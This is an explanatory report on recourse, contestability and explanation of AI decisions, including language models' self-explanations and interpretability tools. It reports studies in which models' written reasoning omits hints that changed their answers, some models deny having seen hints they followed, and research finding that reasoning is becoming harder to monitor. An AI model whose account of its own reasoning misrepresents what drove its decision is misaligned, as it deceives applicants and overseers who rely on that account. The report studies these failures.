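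Part of the extra effort that robust advice requires comes from the search method rather than from robustness itself. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, give an algorithm that finds the best robust advice for linear models. If the total change to the coefficients is limited, the worst case puts the whole change into one coefficient, so the algorithm needs to check only two cases for each input. They scored advice by the loss plus λ times the effort required, under the worst model, with lower scores being better. ROAR's score was 21% to 100% higher than the algorithm's on German credit data, and 63% to 2,500% higher on American small-business loans. For a neural network, the algorithm uses a linear approximation and can't guarantee the best advice.

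Comparisons of this kind depend on running other researchers' methods as those researchers intended. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) collected 27 recourse methods and checked each against its published claims. They note that earlier collections had no systematic way to do this.

A lender could also promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within a year, so that the lender, not the applicant, bears the risk that a retrained model would reject them. The lender would then have good reason not to recommend changes that raise the score without making repayment more likely. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, advise against recommending such changes in any case, because they may no longer raise the score if the model is retrained after many applicants have made them.

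### Four levels of contestability

Someone who contests a refusal claims that the lender should have approved the loan in the first place. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this precise by comparing the decision a person received with two others:

- The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if the person really would repay and 0 if not.
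- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability of repayment given the facts x, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the facts on file, which may be wrong.

"Correct" means correct by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who repay and has chosen how much risk to accept. Whether its threshold is fair is a separate question.

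| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the person would really do | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the true facts about the person warrant | Errors on file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some very similar set of facts | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
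| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some very similar set of facts | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

A refusal can be right at one level and wrong at another. If people with an applicant's record have a 20% chance of repaying, refusing them all is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for each one who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender committed to its own standards should reverse a decision when someone shows an error at either of the top two levels. Errors at the lower two levels are much weaker grounds for reversal, since most models make mistakes somewhere.

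### Why common explanations show only a nearby error

Selbst and Barocas argued that people can find faults in a decision by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. Freiesleben and colleagues proved for three kinds of explanation that, even if the person's intuition is sound, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case being explained.

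A counterfactual can show that a model refused one applicant but would have approved a nearly identical one. Intuitively, the two should get the same decision, so the model has made a mistake, but the mistake may be the approval. In one numerical example, each applicant has a single input x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, and approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The lender should have refused both, so correcting the error would not help the applicant at 0.2.

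With LIME, the intuition is about direction, such as that a higher income should never make repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient and its small model fits the original closely enough, some of the original model's probabilities must be wrong. The nearby decisions may still all be right, because an applicant whose probability of repayment is estimated at 0.8 would also be approved at the correct value of 0.6.

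The Anchors method searches for a condition, such as a loan term above a certain length, under which the model nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases. An applicant may know of another fact that justifies the opposite decision. If enough similar cases meet the condition and share that fact, the model must be deciding some of them wrongly, though not necessarily the applicant's own.

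Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in German credit data. A decision tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money isn't a sign of reliability, but the proof applies here too, because the approval at 1,382 could be the mistake. The tree classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, so applicants would have had a stronger case against using the model at all than against any one of its decisions.

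The proof weakens the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, but how much it does so depends on what a person needs to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They define contestability as having information a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and they also count demands for review or correction. If the evidence only has to start a review, the odd result at 1,382 should be enough to make someone at the bank review the decision.

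### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is an error in the data. If the lender trusts its model, and the model would approve the person based on correct data, the lender has no grounds to keep refusing. Not every error changes the outcome, since correcting only the loan applicant's late payment would still result in a refusal. The researchers therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

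A second kind is disagreement among equally good models, called predictive multiplicity. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A lender that picked one arbitrarily had at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly. That figure comes from how the lender chose its model, and does not mean that a particular refusal is 30% likely to be wrong. Such disagreement seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically.

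The third kind is evidence about something that was not an input to the model. If a program flags a student for cheating, the student can produce drafts or a version history. No model has estimated how much such evidence should count, so the student has to persuade somebody.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions on average when they have more evidence, but the proof holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment and approves 100 people who each have an 85% chance. About 15 of these decisions will be wrong. New evidence then shows that 50 have a 95% chance and 50 have a 75% chance, so the lender refuses the second group. Now about 40 decisions are wrong, nearly all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender still makes more money than before if a default costs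 four times what a repaid loan earns. More evidence can help a lender while harming applicants overall, though this is less likely when applicants choose what to submit.

The researchers argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence, through its rights to receive information, express a view and contest a decision. They accept that providing it would burden lenders, who would have to train extra models and risk revealing trade secrets.

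### Letting people choose the questions

All of this evidence concerns whether a prediction was accurate. A person may also object that a model used information it should not have, and a counterfactual can strongly support that objection. In the law school experiment, explanations for Black students included statements such as "if your exam score had been 33.5 and you had been white". Huang and Grote think a statement that a different race alone would have changed the outcome can be sufficient grounds to demand that a decision be revoked.

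Recourse needs inputs that people can change, while objections often concern traits they cannot, such as race, sex or age. A lender looking for useful advice would never produce a counterfactual about those traits, because nobody could act on it. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. Checking for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals, because a model's decision about a Black woman might change only when her race and sex are changed together. With three such traits there are 7 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

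Recourse assumes that the lender and the applicant are cooperating, but they are opponents when the applicant contests a decision, and the lender can choose which true counterfactual to disclose.

Even the right counterfactual may be useful only when combined with other knowledge. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help his case, but he would still have to show that his condition had affected the result and had little bearing on the work, which reports from earlier jobs could support. In a hypothetical case, a health model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern does not apply, but only someone with medical knowledge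 would notice.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. If both the late payment and the debt ratio on file were wrong, the loan applicant could test the corrections separately and together, and learn that both needed proof. For simple errors in a file, Huang and Grote think it is more efficient for the lender to ask people to confirm their data.

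The number of queries has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. To help people use their queries well, Huang and Grote suggest expanding model cards, short documents about a model's performance, to list the inputs that matter most on average. They also want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to advise people on what to ask. The case workers would probably make the most difference to someone in Behm's position, who may not suspect that a personality test is relevant to his illness, but they are the most expensive part of the proposal. Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend.

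## Explaining the decisions of language models

A lender that uses a language model can ask it for reasons. Suppose the lender pastes the refused applicant's file into a chatbot and asks whether to approve the loan. The chatbot says no and, when asked why, answers in a few clear sentences that a debt ratio of 0.4 is too high for someone earning 40,000 euros. This answer is as short and plain as the CJEU requires, but it may not describe the principles "actually applied".

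A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. When a model decides on a loan application and then explains its decision, it produces both in this way, so the explanation is further output from the system that needs explaining. The model can draw on values it computed while reading the application, so its explanation may contain real information about the decision. But it has also learned from human writing which reasons usually accompany a refused loan, so it could cite the applicant's debt ratio even if something else in the application determined the decision.

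*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. One reason it gives is that models can produce coherent but misleading rationales, for instance because they tend to agree with the user. It also warns that the same model may give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, and that asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate.

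### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model calculates each new word from the text that precedes it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may have had no effect on that answer. To test this, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If a mistake in a crucial step makes no difference, the model probably did not rely on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such experiments, notes that the faithfulness of reasoning depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

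Reasoning that a model writes before answering seems no more useful for predicting its behaviour than reasons it gives afterwards. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed two language models, acting as judges, a yes-or-no question and another model's answer, then had them predict that model's answers to altered versions of the question. The judge that was weaker without explanations gained 30.2 percentage points in accuracy from reading the model's prior reasoning and 31.5 from reading reasons given afterwards. The stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6 points. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are older than today's reasoning models (models trained to write long reasoning before answering). But Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions about newer models when they used reasoning traces in place of the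 explanations written for users.

### The hint test

The best-known test of written reasoning adds a hint to a question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question several times and notes its usual answer, say C.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
3. If the usual answer changes to B, the hint caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different.
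4. The researcher reads the reasoning behind the changed answers and counts how often it mentions the hint.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of them, the score is 30%. In the other 28, the model gives a different argument for the hinted answer. In the loan example, the hint might be a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. If the reasoning discussed only the debt ratio, the applicant would not learn about the note, which is the fact they most need to contest the decision.

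In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models hints and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned them, an approach later studies followed. The hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks, but the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes tests in which models even denied having seen any hint while their answers followed it.

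In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave newer models questions containing hints and then examined the models' explanations. In 59% of cases, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B correctly identified whether the hint had determined its answer. Training it on explanations of its own behaviour raised this to 68%. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcripts, scored 64%. The same kind of training did not improve a much smaller Qwen model.

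Success on hinted questions may not carry over to other explanations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hinted questions but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Mayne and colleagues add that the test stops working as models improve, because when a model ignores hints, researchers have no changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

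*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any readable account leaves something out, and after the hint pushed it towards B, a model may still have followed the steps it wrote down. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a record of steps, but a poor one of it as an explanation for the applicant, who would still not know about the manager's note.

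### Predicting answers to altered questions

Simulatability tests, which do not need a hint, check whether an explanation helps a user predict the model's answers to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when a user asks whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", its explanation has misled the user. With longer outputs, an explanation can only narrow the possibilities. Someone who learns that a news summary should include the key event can predict that a summary about the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

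Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict what it will answer. They also tested whether explanations from other models that had given the same answer to the same question would help as much. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

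They also found that when models predicted who earned more than $50,000, badly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the altered case differed from the original in education, and 1.25 times as likely if it differed in occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. In this task, at least, the models seem to have been poor at describing how they used the most relevant facts, and there was little sign that the explanations hid prejudice.

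Two of the same researchers had reported less encouraging results a few months earlier. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked for counterfactual explanations of their own answers usually changed the facts far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse an answer, they tended to change too little, and the answer stayed the same. An applicant who followed such advice could raise their income to the suggested figure and still be refused.

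Karvonen and colleagues studied surprising behaviour by language models in ordinary use. Their system collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real users, and an investigating model looks for something unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, collecting new responses each time. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given code that generates random numbers, and 26 of its 30 responses gave the wrong range for the results. The code had two parameters called "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, which showed that the original names had caused it.

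The researchers then trained models on these findings to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors predict the effect of other edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The models learned more reliably to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. But two small models trained on records of each other's behaviour predicted it as well as models trained on records of their own behaviour predicted theirs, so the researchers found no evidence of special self-knowledge.

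The two studies probably reached different results because they looked at different kinds of decisions. Mayne and colleagues mostly used questions that described patients, employees and households with a few named facts, so an explanation could state a criterion that also applied to the next case. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was unexpected, and its causes were often details nobody would think to mention. Self-explanations may therefore be less useful for strange decisions, which people have most reason to contest, than for routine ones.

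A lender can test the chatbot's explanations instead of relying on them. It can change the debt ratio in an applicant's file to 0.3, run the chatbot 30 times and count the approvals. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. A refused applicant has only the explanation, because running this test requires access to the lender's system and prompt.

### Hard problems without written reasoning

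A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Few people can multiply two long numbers in their heads, for example, so their working on paper shows how they got the answer. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, reported that models need written reasoning less than they used to. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

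Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, partly determines how informative the written reasoning of OpenAI's models is. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without written steps, as did models with certain changes in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link and called on all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. Because every developer tries to lower perplexity, ordinary progress is likely to make written reasoning less informative.

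A loan decision takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A current model could presumably make one without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write may not have contributed to the decision. However, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, found that written reasoning generally reveals how leading models behave, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

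Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. This stage made reasoning more revealing in all three models where it had declined. It also helped models whose reasoning had not declined.

### Tracing features through the network

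Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. As the model processes and generates text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the colour green. Researchers then trace a path from the prompt to the answer by working out which features in earlier layers strengthen or weaken features in later ones.

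Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, studied a very simple decision. They asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Two active features in the middle layers both seemed to stand for green, because similar texts activated them most and they made similar words more likely. Suppressing one of them did not change the answer, but suppressing the other made the model answer "Red".

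The two features had different effects because they fed into different later features. The one whose suppression had no effect fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, which programmers use to specify colours. The other fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers confirmed this by asking the model for the hexadecimal code for green. Suppressing the first feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

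An active feature is not necessarily a reason for the model's answer. A chatbot that reads a loan file may well represent the applicant's sex, which it can infer from a first name, without using it in the decision. To find out whether the feature affects the decision, an inspector has to suppress it and see whether the decision changes.

Choosing which feature to test is still hard. Claude Opus 4.7 was given ten groups of three to five similar features and tried to pick out the one feature in each group that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Information about later connections improved the score to 0.381, and all the information together improved it to 0.355. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and they concern one-word answers about colours. A refusal based on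 a ten-page file would involve many more features.

### Translating activations into text

People need training to interpret features, so researchers have also built tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences. Earlier tools learned from examples in which researchers already knew what the activations contained, but such examples cover only a narrow range of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to train these tools without such examples.

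They make two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising large departures from that style.

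The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had selected the rhyme before writing the line. To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the description captured part of what determined the rhyme.

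Descriptions have also helped researchers find causes that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

However, the descriptions sometimes include made-up details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such errors are easy to catch by checking the prompt, but that errors about a model's internal reasoning are much harder to verify. The researchers look for recurring themes rather than rely on single statements. In a test on a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motive, an automated investigator identified the motive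 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of word fragments for every activation it describes.

### How far to trust the readings

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had helped to develop the autoencoders, tested them along with two other tools for reading activations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and changing the predictor or the settings did not help. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For a loan decision, such a tool might report a high debt ratio and an intention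 to refuse, but not whether the two are connected.

The tools could not alter the model in this test, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The test is therefore not evidence against the interventions on the rhyme or the colour of grass, but it does suggest that reading a model without intervening on it is a weak basis for explaining its decisions. Hidden motives are probably easier to find because researchers implant them through narrow training, which leaves unusual concepts in the activations.

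The two best-known interpretability teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular problems. In December 2026, Lindsey gave similar reasons for the change at Anthropic. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which made it more urgent to examine models' internal workings. Translating activations into text worked well enough for Anthropic to use monitors based on it in production, but Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

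People refused a loan are unlikely to benefit soon from tools that read a model's activations. These tools require access to the model's internal values, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually does not have. Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer, in this case the lender, to explain the decision, even though usually only the provider can inspect the model's internals.

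## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Both the loan officer and the applicant may read an explanation of a loan refusal. The officer must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and the applicant must decide whether to accept the result. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people in roughly the officer's position, who make a decision or complete a task themselves with help from an AI system.

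### Four things that experiments measure

Experiments on explanations usually measure one or more of the following:

- **Satisfaction:** whether people like the explanation or call it useful
- **Trust:** how far people say they believe the system
- **Simulatability:** how well people can predict the system's output
- **Decision quality:** how often people's final decisions are right

Researchers have often treated users' satisfaction and trust as evidence that explanations improve decisions, but both can rise while decisions get worse. An explanation may make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. If a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them, explanations may also make the officer more likely to follow the model's advice on the 20 it gets wrong.

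| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All advice accepted | 78 | 87 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 77 |

With explanations, the officer trusts the model more and makes one more mistake. The officer accepts more right advice, but the increase in overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice, outweighs that benefit. An officer who accepted all the model's advice would get 80 decisions right, so the review improves on the model only if the officer can tell good advice from bad.

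*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested an assistant that explains a system's advice in conversation, found a similar pattern. People who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Trust therefore had no significant correlation with accuracy. People who understood the system better also over-relied on it more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly recommends measuring people's performance and their recovery from the system's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

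### Early experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people, most of whom had a model's help, to estimate New York apartment prices. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices. The model used either two inputs or eight, and these participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

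People found the two-input model with visible coefficients the easiest to predict. But they followed it no more closely than they followed the eight-input black box, although copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the model's coefficients, including the one for bathrooms that caused the error, corrected the price less than people who could not. The difference, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

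The likely cause was too much information. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between readable and black-box models almost disappeared. These results are compatible with the pneumonia study, in which researchers found a dangerous pattern by examining a readable model as a whole, which someone handling one case after another has less opportunity to do.

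Other early studies had reported that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. Anything that made those people follow the model more often would have improved their results.

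Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time.

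Explanations did not significantly improve performance on any of the three tasks. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law school questions but raised it on the book reviews, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Participants still liked the explanations. On the law school questions, 63% of people who saw one of the expert-written versions said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

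Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they saw the AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

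Making people think first reduced the harm from wrong AI advice but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw the explanation followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the groups that had to think first, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. People with no AI found the right ingredient in these meals 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to think first and 8% for those who immediately saw the advice.

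The designs that forced participants to think made no significant difference to performance across all the meals together, including those where the AI was right. Participants also liked these designs less, so a lender that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred might well choose the one that led to more overreliance.

### The verdict from meta-analyses

The best current evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. A 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results from 74 studies, mostly of older AI systems. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations did not change that.

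In October 2026, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to raise an average performer above roughly 70% of people working without help. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

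The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is more favourable than the 2024 result, but it is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The experiments with explanations differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. People also gained most from AI where it was better than they were, and there they could have improved just by accepting more of its advice. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

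Explanations may help more when people can learn from the results of their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 older studies and found that only 10 had a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. For experiments that provided explanations, the table compares the performance of people with AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

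| | Number of results | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people check when the AI is reliable and adapt accordingly. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else may explain the difference. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues only partly fits this account. Its participants learned the right answer after every case and did better than either the AI or people alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

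Even if feedback makes explanations useful, loan officers get little of it. They may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

Explanations seem likely to help people who would otherwise ignore good advice, but there is little evidence that they help people recognise bad advice. This matters for laws that rely on a human reviewer to protect applicants, because an explanation may make the reviewer less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

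### Comparing people with the best possible decision

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, either people used it badly or there was little for it to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell these apart using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with given information:

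R = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here v is the information available, a is an action such as approving a loan, s is the unknown truth, such as whether the applicant would repay, and u(a, s) is the payoff. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each v occurs with each s, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants would repay, and each correct decision scores 1 point. An ideal decision-maker who sees no files approves everyone and averages 0.60. If the best possible use of the files would raise that average to 0.80, the files are worth 0.20.

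An explanation cannot raise the best possible score of 0.80, because software computes the explanation from the file and the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has both gains nothing from the explanation. An explanation can help only people who do not make full use of the file. If loan officers score 0.72 without explanations and 0.75 with them, the explanations have raised their score by 0.03 out of a possible 0.08.

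Researchers can estimate how much explanations could improve people's decisions before showing an explanation to anyone. They record the decisions people make without explanations and calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could improve on them using the available data. If the possible improvement is close to zero, no explanation can help much. The method requires cases with known outcomes, which lenders lack for applicants they refused. The estimate can also be too low if people know something that is not in the data, such as what a doctor learned from seeing the patient. Guo and colleagues test for this by checking whether the ideal decision-maker scores higher when it also has people's decisions.

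They used the method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In the first, people had to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

The second reanalysis covered the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' study, where the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure. The study doesn't show that explanations never help, since people are already good at recognising whether a reviewer liked a beer.

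However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the uncertainty intervals for random and LIME highlights overlap. Random highlights cannot show anyone why the model called a review fake, so much of the improvement with LIME highlights may have come from people accepting more advice from a model that was far better at the task than they were. The decision-theoretic test measures whether an explanation improves decisions, but researchers need a comparison like this one to find out why it does.

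### Whether people read them

An explanation cannot help someone who does not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict which students at a Portuguese university would drop out, so that the university could offer those students extra support. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation or one presented as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 participants, who each judged 15 students.

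In the study's second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who saw it, 87% failed to follow it, although all had passed an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

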